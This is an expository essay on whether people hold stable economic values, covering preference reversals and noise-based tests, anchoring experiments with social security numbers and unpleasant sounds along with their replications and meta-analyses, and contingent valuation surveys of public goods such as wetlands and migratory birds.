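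Loss aversion does not easily explain the near-zero correlation between selling and buying prices either. People who dislike losses more should demand more and pay less, which pushes the correlation down. People who mind risk less should demand more and pay more, which pushes it up. These two effects would have to cancel almost exactly. Chapman and colleagues also measured loss aversion directly in three ways, and none of the measures predicted the size of a person's gap between the two prices. Other researchers have found such a link among students and, with a physical object, in a German sample, so loss aversion may still matter for some people and goods.

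These results don't fit either simple view well. If people had a single value for a ticket, they should not give two unrelated prices for it. If they made up a figure on the spot, they should not give much the same figure for a similar ticket later in the survey. In one theory that fits, Cautious Utility, a person knows a thing's value only as a range. If she thinks a ticket is worth between $3 and $5, caution leads her to pay no more than $3 and accept no less than $5. Both ends of the range may be stable, and people with a high top end need not have a high bottom end. The woman asked about the wetland may also know its value only as a range, but a much wider one.

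### Reversals without a change of preference

Random error does much better at explaining disagreements between choices and prices. Suppose that every one of 100 people prefers a safer bet to a long shot. They sometimes slip when choosing, so they pick the safer bet 80% of the time. Pricing is harder, and they put the higher price on the safer bet only 55% of the time. If a slip in choosing has no connection with a slip in pricing, the number of people who give each pair of answers is the product of the two rates:

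| | Prices safer bet higher | Prices long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses safer bet | 44 | 36 |
| Chooses long shot | 11 | 9 |

So 36 people show the classic reversal and only 11 show the opposite one. Nobody's preference has changed, but an experimenter who saw more than three times as many reversals in one direction might well conclude that pricing had changed people's preferences. The difference between 36 and 11 is 25, which is also the difference between the 80 people who choose the safer bet and the 55 who price it higher. These two differences are equal in any such table, so classic reversals outnumber opposite ones exactly when more people choose the safer bet than price it higher.

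O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, work out how far this can go. They start with one person who has to compare a lottery with a sum of cash *y*. Her preference is stable, which means that one amount *v* makes her indifferent between cash and the lottery, however anyone asks. When she chooses, an error shifts *v* up or down, and she takes the cash if *y* is above the shifted amount. When she states a value, she reports *v* plus a different error. Write *F*c(*x*) and *F*v(*x*) for the probability that the error in a choice or a valuation is no greater than *x*. Then

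probability that she chooses the cash = *F*c(*y* − *v*)

probability that she values the lottery below *y* = *F*v(*y* − *v*).

If the errors only have to average zero, these probabilities can take any values. Suppose the lottery is worth $10 to her and someone offers her $11. Her error is +$2 on 80% of occasions and −$8 on the other 20%, which averages zero. She then treats the lottery as worth $12 in four cases out of five and refuses the $11, although she actually prefers the $11 to the lottery. If errors could be this lopsided, no set of answers could refute the claim that preferences are stable.

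So the economists assume that errors are symmetric: an error of +$2 is as likely as one of −$2, which makes negative errors as likely as positive ones. If *y* is greater than *v*, she must choose the cash at least half the time and value the lottery below *y* at least half the time. If *y* is less than *v*, she must do each at most half the time. With stable preferences, the two probabilities therefore can't be on opposite sides of one half, but they need not be equal. The people in the example fit this condition, with probabilities of 80% and 55%. If each of them had priced the safer bet higher only 45% of the time, symmetric errors around a stable preference could not have explained their answers.

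Experimenters rarely ask one person the same question often enough to estimate her probabilities, so they look at groups, and a group can break the rule even when each member follows it. Suppose half of a group prefer the safer bet, always choose it, and are equally likely to price either bet higher. The other half prefer the long shot, always price it higher, and are equally likely to choose either bet. Overall, 75% choose the safer bet but only 25% price it higher. To exclude such cases, one has to assume that people with different preferences make the same kinds of errors. To require both of the group's percentages to fall on the same side of 50%, one also has to assume that preferences are spread evenly around their average.

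### What 747 experiments rule out

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these conditions to 323 earlier and 424 newer experiments on risky choices. Nearly all the earlier experiments were on preference reversals, and in the newer ones the same people both chose and gave valuations. People chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied, the usual pattern, in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. Researchers have usually tested whether the share of people who choose the safer option equals the share who value it more highly. This test rejects stable preferences in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the newer ones. But stable preferences imply equal shares in general only if people make the same errors in both tasks, and few would expect that.

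The table shows the results when the errors may differ. "Outside" means the observed shares break the condition, and "rejected" means they break it by more than chance would readily explain.

| Assumed along with stable preferences | Earlier: outside | Earlier: rejected | Newer: outside | Newer: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric errors | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Errors also unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |
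| Preferences also symmetric | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |

Even under the strictest assumptions, 80 to 90% of the experiments are statistically consistent with stable preferences, far more than many readers of the reversal literature would have expected.

Results can easily be consistent with stable preferences, however, because even the strictest condition allows half of all possible pairs of shares, and the earlier experiments averaged only about 100 participants each. The Las Vegas gamblers chose the two bets about equally often but priced the safer one higher only about 12% of the time, which is right at the limit of what that condition allows. Error alone could explain this only if most of them preferred the long shot and their choices were little better than coin tosses. If all the assumptions were true, the test should reject no more than about 5% of experiments by chance, but it rejected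 20% of the earlier ones. So in at least some of those experiments, either preferences were unstable or another assumption was wrong.

### Linking each person's answers

The newer experiments allow a stricter test because they record a choice and a valuation from the same person. Suppose people value a lottery at $20 on average and one participant values it at $14. Some of the difference is probably error, so the lottery is likely worth a little more than $14 to her, and she should refuse $14 in cash for it more often than not. In the 1,748 cases where people compared options at roughly their own stated value and that value was below average, they took the safer option 55% of the time, although the prediction was less than half.

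For a formal test, O'Donoghue and colleagues divided the newer experiments into 84 groupings. Each grouping used one valuation task and several choices with different values of *y*, and had 815 participants on average. They assumed that preferences and errors all follow normal distributions (bell curves) and that the errors are independent of the preferences and of each other. The chance that someone takes the safer option then depends on *y*, the average valuation and her own valuation:

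Φ[α + β₁(*y* − average valuation) + β₂(*y* − her valuation)].

The function Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, with zero giving one half. The term α is zero if the average preference behind people's choices equals the average preference behind their valuations. In that case, if *y* is set at the average valuation, a person who stated exactly that value should be equally likely to choose either option.

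The economists rejected equal averages for choices and valuations in 77% of the groupings with this method and in 82% with another that estimates both averages directly. But the differences had no consistent direction, contrary to what older experiments had led people to expect. Choices showed more aversion to risk than valuations in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other. The direction varied more with the type of question. When people compared a certain sum with a lottery that had two possible outcomes, choices tended to be more cautious than valuations, and the person in the example would take the sum about 63% of the time. When the lottery had three possible outcomes, valuations tended to be more cautious, and she would take the sum about 42% of the time. When both options were lotteries with two outcomes, there was no clear tendency.

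The same newer experiments mostly pass one test of stable preferences and mostly fail another because the tests detect different things. Suppose that people choose as if a lottery were worth $16 on average but value it at $20, so their preferences differ between the two tasks. If the experimenter offers $25, most people choose the cash and most value the lottery below $25, so the experiment passes. At $12, most choose the lottery and most value it above $12, so it passes again. It would fail only with an offer between $16 and $20, when most people would choose the cash but value the lottery above the offer. With several offers and linked answers, a researcher can estimate the two averages and see that they are $4 apart.

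The stricter test also depends on stricter assumptions, so a failure is harder to interpret. People's valuations were not symmetric. The median was $2.77 above the average because some unusually low figures pulled the average down. This skew could have caused some of the rejections even if preferences were stable. I would not expect it to account for a failure rate of about 80%, but the test cannot separate the effect of skew from that of instability.

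If preferences are stable, the estimates also imply that people make larger errors when choosing than when stating values, since their choices were roughly twice as variable. This is the opposite of the worked example. Suppose instead that all 100 people prefer the long shot, price it higher 80% of the time, and choose it only 55% of the time. Then 45% of 80, or 36 people, choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and 55% of 20, or 11 people, do the reverse. These are the same counts of reversals as before, but from people with the opposite preference. Reversals alone therefore cannot show which bet people prefer, and one has to look at the consistent answers.

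### A stable value read with bias

All of these tests assume that people's errors don't tend in one direction. Some newer theories drop that assumption but still assume a stable preference. O'Donoghue and colleagues mention two examples from 2026. Bouchouicha and colleagues study choices that people see singly or in a list, and Shubatt and Yang study different ways of asking for a value. Both build on the idea that people perceive amounts imprecisely, much as they perceive brightness or distance. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) applied this idea to risk.

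Imprecision can cause bias because a person who is unsure of a quantity may sensibly adjust her estimate towards what is typical. Suppose someone cares only about average winnings. A long shot gives her a 10% chance of $40, worth $4, and a safer bet gives her a 90% chance of $5, worth $4.50. When she compares the bets side by side, she judges the chances accurately and chooses the safer one. When she prices each bet alone, she is less sure of the chances and moves each a quarter of the way towards 50%. She then treats 10% as 20% and 90% as 80%, so she prices the long shot at $8 and the safer bet at $4. She would reverse nearly every time, with a probability below a half of choosing the long shot and above a half of pricing it higher, even though she prefers the safer bet throughout.

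This kind of stability is less reassuring for an agency, because a shared bias does not cancel out in a total as random errors mostly do. The test on the 84 groupings assumes unbiased errors, so one would expect a high rate of rejection whether people constructed their preferences or reported stable ones with bias.

To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter could change how precisely people perceive the options. She could ask each question several times to see how much a person's answers vary, then make the probabilities easier to grasp, with pictures or more time, and ask again. If people have stable values, their stated prices and their choices should agree more as the variation shrinks, and both should settle on the same ranking whichever method came first. If people construct their values, the answers could vary less while the two methods still disagreed, or the final ranking could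 depend on which method came first.

The evidence on buying and selling prices leans towards construction. Johnson and colleagues removed the gap by changing the order of people's thoughts, and there is no obvious reason why that would work if people were reporting a stable value with noise. The lack of correlation between the two prices is also hard to explain by a shared bias, which would lower all the buying prices and raise all the selling prices but leave people in much the same order. Each person could still have a single value if she had her own bias for buying and another for selling. But then her selling price would reflect her bias as much as her value, and it is hard to see what would distinguish this from having one value as a buyer and another as a seller.

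## Consistent answers built on an arbitrary first number

Consistent answers do not show that a person held those values before anyone asked. Suppose two women have the same taste in wine. The first says she would pay $9 for an ordinary bottle and $12 for a better one. The second says $28 and $38, only because she has just seen a higher number. Each woman's answers are consistent, but an economist who saw only these answers would wrongly conclude that the second woman likes wine more.

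Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec named this pattern in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). Answers are coherent when they respond sensibly to differences in quality or quantity, and arbitrary when an irrelevant influence sets their overall level. The economist Gary Becker had observed in 1962 that even people who choose at random from what they can afford will buy less of a good when its price rises. Someone with $10 who spends a random share of it on apples will buy five on average at $1 each, but only two and a half at $2. Economists therefore can't infer that buyers have settled values just because demand falls as prices rise.

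### Wine, keyboards and social security numbers

In the first of their six experiments, Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including keyboards and wine, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number, a US identification number, into a price, so a number ending in 12 became $12. These digits are unrelated to the value of the products. Students said whether they would buy each product at that price and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase, because a random draw decided whether a student could buy a product, either at the first price or through the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

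The table shows average willingness to pay (WTP) for four of the products, with the students divided into fifths by their two digits.

| Last two digits | Keyboard | Trackball | Rare wine | Average wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $8.64 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $11.82 | $22.45 | $14.45 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $13.45 | $18.09 | $12.55 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $21.18 | $24.55 | $15.45 |
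| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $26.18 | $37.55 | $27.91 |

Students with the highest numbers would pay $56 for the keyboard, while those with the lowest would pay $16. Across the six products, students with numbers in the upper half gave prices 57% to 107% higher than the rest. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one.

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the individual averages are imprecise, and prices for the average wine barely rose between the second fifth and the fourth. The shared ranking is also not very surprising, because the students had read descriptions that made it obvious which wine was better. The ranking holds only among people who saw similar numbers. Students in the highest fifth would pay more for the trackball than students in the lowest fifth would pay for the keyboard.

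### Pricing an unpleasant sound

A student who doesn't know what a trackball costs might take any price as a hint. To rule this out, the experimenters chose a high-pitched scream played through headphones, which had no market price and which people could fully experience before valuing it.

In the second experiment, 132 people heard the scream for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents, and a third group saw no price. Everyone then stated the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, answering three times for each duration. The 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for the 10-cent group. The group with no anchor asked for 43.9 cents, not significantly different from the 10-cent group, so only the high anchor clearly had an effect.

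Prices fell after the first round, but the two anchored groups showed no sign of converging over the nine trials. People still responded sensibly to duration, asking on average for 28 cents to hear 10 seconds of the sound, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. The ratios between the prices for different durations were about the same whichever anchor people had seen.

### How a first choice could settle later prices

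Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices for a good, from *L* to *H*. She buys at any price below *L* and refuses any price above *H*. At a price *p* within the range, her values don't determine her answer (philosophers would call her preferences incomplete), but she has to give one anyway. Her answer then becomes a precedent and narrows the range, to the part from *p* to *H* if she says yes and to the part from *L* to *p* if she says no.

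In their example, a student whose number ends in 25 might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. She says, for whatever reason, that she would buy the average bottle for $25. When she later states her willingness to pay, she has to name between $25 and $30 for that bottle and something higher for the rare one. Her prices are in the right order, but both depend on her first answer, which could have been no.

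The model doesn't specify how she decides within the range, and this affects whether a higher anchor raises her price. Suppose she tosses a coin to answer yes or no, then names the midpoint of the remaining range as her price for the average wine. With an anchor of $10, she names $20 after a yes and $7.50 after a no, an average of $13.75. With an anchor of $25, she names $27.50 or $15, an average of $21.25. If instead her chance of saying yes falls steadily from 100% at $5 to zero at $30, she names $17.50 on average whatever the anchor, because she refuses higher anchors more often. On these assumptions, the anchor changes her average price only if her yes-or-no answer depends too little on the amount.

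The fifth experiment, with 44 students, suggests that first answers depend weakly on the amount offered. When the first question offered 10 cents to hear a sound again, 55% agreed, and when it offered 90 cents, 73% agreed, a difference that could easily be chance. By the third question, the figures were 41% and 82%. The students seem to have formed a minimum price by then.

That experiment also tested whether the first number matters more than later ones. One group saw anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, each with a different but similarly unpleasant sound, and the other group saw them in reverse order. For the third sound, the group that started at 10 cents and had just seen 90 asked for 45 cents, while the group that started at 90 and had just seen 10 asked for 63. If people had treated each anchor as equally good information, the order should not have mattered.

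The third experiment gives clearer evidence that people use their own earlier prices as precedents. Ninety students, with anchors from the first three digits of their social security numbers, priced sounds that lasted up to ten minutes. Those with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76. Some heard about the shortest sound first and others about the longest:

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
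|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 (100 seconds) | $5.56 (300 seconds) | $7.15 (600 seconds) |
| Longest first | $5.16 (600 seconds) | $3.65 (300 seconds) | $2.01 (100 seconds) |

The two groups' first prices were fairly close, although one group's first sound lasted six times as long as the other's. Each group then adjusted from its own first price, asking more for longer sounds or less for shorter ones. As a result, people asked for $2 more to hear the longest sound if they priced it last than if they priced it first.

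### Markets and trade-offs without money

Bidding against others did not remove the effect of the first number in the fourth experiment, though economists might expect a market to correct arbitrary prices. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid for the chance to be paid to hear the sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Groups that had first considered 10 cents bid 67 cents on average for a minute of the sound, and groups that had first considered $1 bid $2.11. Bids converged within each group over nine rounds, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed apart. Participants could learn only from the bids of people who had seen the same anchor.

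Ariely and colleagues also looked for the effect in choices that didn't involve money. In their sixth experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and listening to the sound. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of sound would put up with an average of 82 seconds, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. Both groups would endure more sound to avoid a larger drink.

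But the money anchors had no detectable effect on how people compared the sound with other unpleasant things. In the third experiment, students given high and low anchors ranked the sound similarly in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. In the fifth, 72% of one group and 64% of the other chose the sound over having a finger squeezed in a vise, though with 44 participants this experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

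### Paying for poetry or being paid to hear it

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay to paint a fence by presenting the chore as a rare treat. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tested whether a question could have a similar effect. They told 146 students that Ariely, their professor, would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. They asked half whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. They then told everyone that the reading was free. Of the students first asked about paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those first asked about being paid.

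A second experiment showed that the arbitrary starting point could be positive or negative. Researchers first asked some students about paying to hear a poetry reading, and others about being paid to hear it. The first group offered money on average, and offered more for a longer reading. The second group demanded money, and demanded more for a longer reading. Each group's answers made sense on their own, but an extra minute raised the reading's value for the first group and lowered it for the second.

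The students may have taken the question as a clue to how good the reading would be, so in a third experiment 81 students heard a minute of it before answering. Both questions were on the same page, and the last digit of each student's social security number determined which one to answer, so everyone could see that the assignment was arbitrary. Afterwards, 49% of those asked about paying would attend for free, compared with 9% of the others. Both groups still wanted money to attend on average, $1.13 for those asked about paying and $4.46 for the others, so the question did not make the reading appealing to everyone. The experimenters also deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and acknowledge that some experiences are plainly good or bad.

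### Smaller effects in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the first experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, 2012). Students generated a random number on a computer instead of using their social security numbers. Among the 78 who stated their WTP, the correlation between anchor and price was close to zero for all six goods. Those with the highest numbers would pay $28 for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest would pay $31. Another 79 students stated their willingness to accept (WTA), and the correlation was significant for only one good. Anchors had no effect on the prices people put on lotteries.

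Fudenberg and colleagues, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* (2016), conclude that anchoring is real but small. They note that people with the highest anchors stated a higher willingness to accept (WTA) for every good than people with the lowest, which would be unlikely if anchors had no effect.

The experiment with the unpleasant sound has also proved hard to repeat. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) found that people with the high anchor asked for about 29% more than people with the low one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original difference was 50%. The weaker result matters because the experiment was meant to show that anchors work even when people have nothing left to learn about what they are pricing.

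Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, had more success with consumer goods. They varied the procedure to find out why the first experiment had worked in one place and failed in another. Some of their 116 students used social security numbers and others drew a numbered card, and some took part in class and others in a laboratory. An extra dollar on the anchor raised average WTP by 19 cents, and neither difference in procedure had a detectable effect. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the figure was 23 cents whether they thought they were in a class exercise or an academic experiment. In a third, it was 26 cents, and asking people to recall what they had paid for similar goods did not reduce it.

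Yoon and colleagues found that anchors had more influence when they covered a wide range of plausible prices. For a box of chocolates, $25 was more than about 90% of people would pay, so anchors of $25 and $75 were both far too high. For a keyboard, $25 was low and $75 was high. Fudenberg and colleagues had used goods for which fewer of the anchors were plausible, which may explain part, but not all, of their result.

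### Numbers that people take as hints

Another explanation is that anchors work when people think they contain information. A social security number should not seem informative, but Yoon and colleagues cite an earlier pair of experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants said they had considered it informative. Someone who mistakes a random number for a hint about a product's price has a false belief, and her answer may be a sensible response to that belief.

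Researchers in Amsterdam tested anchors that nobody could reasonably mistake for a hint about value. Each of 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Students with numbers in the upper half asked for €6.07 on average and the others for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each extra euro on the anchor had added 20 cents to the asking price, as in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, the two averages would have differed by about €1.

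The Amsterdam researchers also pooled experiments with real stakes. Anchors raised valuations when they were informative or when participants might have thought they were, but had no effect in the few experiments that made their randomness completely clear. The researchers classed the cards used by Yoon and colleagues as anchors that participants might have thought informative, because the instructions did not rule out a link between the number and the true price. This objection is fair for the third of those experiments, in which the experimenters made a separate deck for each product, with numbers chosen to suit it. It is less convincing for the first, in which people copied one number next to six different products. The same number can hardly be a good hint about the price of both a box of chocolates and a keyboard, yet the cards had about as much effect as social security numbers.

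The poetry experiments are also hard to explain as responses to a hint, at least once students had heard a sample and could see both questions. But in the third experiment, the size of the digit had no effect. Students' answers depended on whether the question was about paying or being paid, so the result doesn't show that arbitrary amounts influence people's answers.

### What the pooled studies find

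*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.267, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.194 to 0.338. At that correlation, differences in the anchor account for about 7% of the variation in people's prices. In the original experiment with 55 students, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, which corresponds to 10% to 27% of the variation.

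The average depends on the type of anchor:

| Type of anchor | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 | 0.205 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 20 | 0.275 |
| Relevant to the good | 10 | 0.415 |

These figures support the idea that people respond more to numbers they can take as hints. They don't show that truly uninformative numbers influence answers, because the studies with random anchors include those that used social security numbers. The correlation was also lower, at 0.163, in studies where every participant had money at stake, but incentives made no clear difference once Li and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies.

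Schley and Weingarten's much broader meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results on numerical judgements of all kinds, including answers to factual questions. On average, answers were 0.825 standard deviations higher after high anchors than after low ones. The correlation that Li and colleagues found converts to roughly 0.55 on this scale, so anchors seem to affect prices less than they affect numerical judgements in general. Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects, or none, when anchors were random or participants had incentives. However, a preprint of their work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives made no difference.

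Researchers may have exaggerated the average effect by publishing successful experiments and leaving failures unpublished. Li and colleagues found few small studies with small effects, which is consistent with such bias, but a formal test did not detect a significant imbalance. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting in the smaller set of studies they examined. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias in the wider literature, but the average effect remained large after they corrected for it. Publication bias therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the effect on prices.

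### How much of the claim survives

The evidence supports a weaker version of the original claim about amounts. A number that people see first can change what they say they would pay, but threefold differences are not typical, and the effect may disappear when people can see that the number is random. In the consumer-goods experiments that found an effect, each extra dollar in the first number raised the amount people said they would pay by roughly 20 cents.

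The opening number in a survey about a public good rarely looks random. An interviewer who asks whether a household would pay $100 for the wetland seems to be suggesting what protection costs. The largest correlation Li and colleagues found between opening numbers and stated values, above 0.8, came from a 1998 field experiment on an environmental good, though they treat it as an outlier. Even if each extra dollar in the opening number raised the average answer by only 20 cents, opening with $100 instead of $25 would raise that average by $15, adding $1.5 million to the total for 100,000 households.

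Rankings hold up better when one option is clearly better than another of the same kind. People with the same anchor put the rare wine above the average one and asked for more money to hear a longer sound. This is good evidence that they preferred the better wine and disliked the sound, but they could do so without having a settled value in money for either. Rankings between unlike things are less secure. The anchor changed how much sound people would endure to avoid an unpleasant drink, and the poetry question changed whether they wanted to attend a free reading, though both findings come from a few experiments with students. A decision about the wetland is also a choice between unlike things, because households have to rank its protection against whatever else they could do with the money.

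## Prices for public goods and the attitudes behind them

Mentioning a number first can raise the amount people say they would pay, and most surveys about public goods include a number in the question. In a typical contingent valuation survey, the interviewer describes a project, says what it would cost each household, and asks whether the person would vote for it.

### From votes to an average

Carson, Flores and Meade (2001) describe in *Contingent Valuation* what most of these surveys contain. In a survey about the wetland, the interviewer would describe it, explain who would protect it and how, and say how households would pay, perhaps through a one-time tax. After the vote, she would ask people why they answered as they did and record their income and other characteristics. Respondents usually spend 20 to 40 minutes learning about the good. Carson and colleagues doubt that people spend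 much longer on a private purchase of similar price, such as a meal at a new restaurant. They add that respondents must believe that they might have to pay and that officials will use their answers.

A vote shows only whether a person's willingness to pay (WTP) is above or below the stated cost, so researchers give different costs to different groups. Suppose the wetland survey produces these votes:

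| Cost to the household | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| $20 | 70% |
| $50 | 40% |
| $100 | 20% |
| $200 | 10% |

If people vote sincerely, 70% of respondents would pay at least $20, which adds $14 to the average. 40% would pay at least $50, and the extra $30 from them adds $12. The next two steps add $10 each, so average WTP is at least $46. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to the shares and take the area under it as the average. They then multiply the average by the number of households to get a total, which would be at least $4.6 million for 100,000 households.

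A few yes votes at very high prices can greatly change this figure. If the researchers had also asked about a cost of $1,000 and 5% had voted yes, those votes would have raised the minimum average by $40, to $86. For this reason, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) checked how much their own estimates in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* depended on a $1,000 price.

Votes also tend to give higher estimates than open questions. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an experiment at the Exploratorium, a San Francisco museum, in which visitors considered paying to save seabirds or reduce car accidents. The average WTP inferred from yes-or-no answers was about four times the average that other visitors named unprompted, or about twice with a different statistical method. Some economists prefer votes because they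 think a yes-or-no question gives people less reason to answer strategically. But the gap was similar when visitors estimated quantities such as the height of California's tallest redwood, which they had no strategic reason to exaggerate. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people's answers shift towards the number in the question.

### Why courts and agencies ask

Courts and agencies use these surveys mainly to estimate non-use value, which other methods mostly miss. The issue became urgent in the United States after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, oil companies must pay for lost non-use value if someone can measure it reliably. According to *Misleading Quantification*, a critical account from the Cato Institute, the Department of the Interior had already accepted contingent valuation in 1986 as a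 possible way to measure damage to natural resources.

The sums can be very large, since $10 from each of 100 million households comes to $1 billion. Some critics see this as a flaw in the method. Carson and colleagues reply that it follows from what a public good is, because everyone who cares about a coast benefits when someone protects it.

Much of the research comes from people connected to one side of these cases. Exxon hired Desvousges and his colleagues, although one of them, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that the company did not influence their choice of topics. One of Carson's co-authors worked at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that wrote the federal rules on damages from oil spills.

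### Feelings expressed in dollars

An economic preference compares outcomes, such as having a wetland and having $60 more to spend. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable reaction to one thing, and a person can love herons without weighing them against anything else. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people who answer a WTP question about a public good mostly report an attitude, using dollars to express how strongly they feel about the cause.

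Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, showed 1,441 museum visitors short headlines about public problems, such as pollution threatening the peregrine falcon, each with a one-sentence remedy. Some visitors said what they would pay. Others rated the problem's importance, their political support for the remedy, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The researchers ranked 37 problems by the average answer to each question. The ranking by willingness to pay correlated 0.76 to 0.84 with the other three, nearly as high as its own reliability of 0.87.

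This agreement is also consistent with economic preferences, since people who had them would pay more to solve problems they considered important. Kahneman and colleagues therefore compare the surveys with a task in which nobody is buying anything. They asked 899 adults eligible for jury service about 28 cases in which a firm had harmed a customer. The ranking of cases by punitive damages awarded correlated 0.80 with the ranking by outrage and 0.92 with the ranking by how severely people wanted to punish the firm. These dollar answers followed people's feelings much as the survey answers did, even though consumer theory does not apply to awarding damages.

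Dollars were also a poor scale for expressing those feelings. Two people may feel the same way about three causes, but one might offer $5, $10 and $20 while the other offers $50, $100 and $200. In the headline study, differences between the problems accounted for only 4% of the variation in WTP, compared with 8% to 16% for the ratings. Replacing each person's dollar amounts with that person's ranking raised the figure to 23%.

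If people choose high or low numbers arbitrarily, a total in dollars will give the most weight to those who happen to choose high ones. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knew how much of the difference between people was arbitrary, but they report that these differences usually had little or no connection with income or involvement in environmental issues. Carson and colleagues, however, report that WTP usually rises with income, though less than proportionally. The dollar amounts therefore probably partly reflect what people can afford.

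Attitudes also depend on what people compare a problem with. When a problem comes up on its own, people tend to compare it with others of the same kind, so a rare cancer may seem a minor health problem while damage to coral reefs may seem a major environmental one. Kahneman and Ritov tested seven pairs of one health problem and one environmental problem. Among people who stated different amounts for the two, only 41% would pay more for the health problem. But when people had to choose which remedy to keep, 66% of answers favoured the health problem. For five pairs of problems of the same kind, stating amounts and choosing gave similar results.

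### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

If people are expressing a feeling, the amount they offer may hardly depend on how much of the good they would get. Kahneman and colleagues propose that people picture a typical case, such as an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and respond to that image. The number of birds then has little effect unless something draws attention to it. A scope test checks whether people would pay more for a larger amount of a good.

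Desvousges and colleagues ran the best-known scope test. They told people in shopping malls about migratory birds that died in ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, and asked what they would pay for wire nets to cover the ponds. Three versions of the questionnaire gave different numbers of birds that the nets would save each year:

| Birds saved each year | Respondents | Average WTP | Median WTP |
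|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but individual answers varied so widely that the study could have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that people might have offered up to $37 more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, which would still be an increase of less than 50% for 100 times as many birds.

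Carson and colleagues object that the questionnaire also gave the numbers as shares of a population of 8.5 million ("much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%"), which makes the programmes sound more alike. They also criticise the use of a short questionnaire that shoppers filled in by themselves. The percentages may explain why people saw little difference between the programmes, but not why they would pay an average of $80 for one that would save almost none of the population.

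### A good inside a larger good

A related problem, called embedding, arises when one good is part of another. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness and others what they would pay for better rescue equipment and staff, which were only part of that preparedness. The two groups offered about the same amount. In Kemp and Maxwell (1993), people said they would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when asked about it alone. When people first said what they would pay for environmental protection in general and then divided that sum among more specific causes, the same protection received only $0.29.

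Economic theory allows for some embedding. Carson and colleagues give an example in which people would pay $100 for cleaner air in Chicago and then $30 more for cleaner air in the Grand Canyon. Others, asked in the opposite order, would pay $60 for the Grand Canyon and then $70 more for Chicago. Both groups value the two improvements together at $130. Each improvement is worth less when it comes second because people have less money left and one improvement can partly substitute for the other. An analyst who added the $100 for Chicago to the $60 for the Grand Canyon would get $160, which is $30 more than either group would pay for both.

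Carson and colleagues argue that these effects can be large for public goods, because people cannot choose how much of a public good they get, as they can with food or clothing. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that this explains the extreme cases. The amounts people say they would pay are too small a share of most people's income for a shortage of money to matter much, and reminding people about substitutes does not change their answers much. If substitution did explain the results, cleaning up a few of Ontario's lakes would satisfy most of the public's demand for clean lakes in the province.

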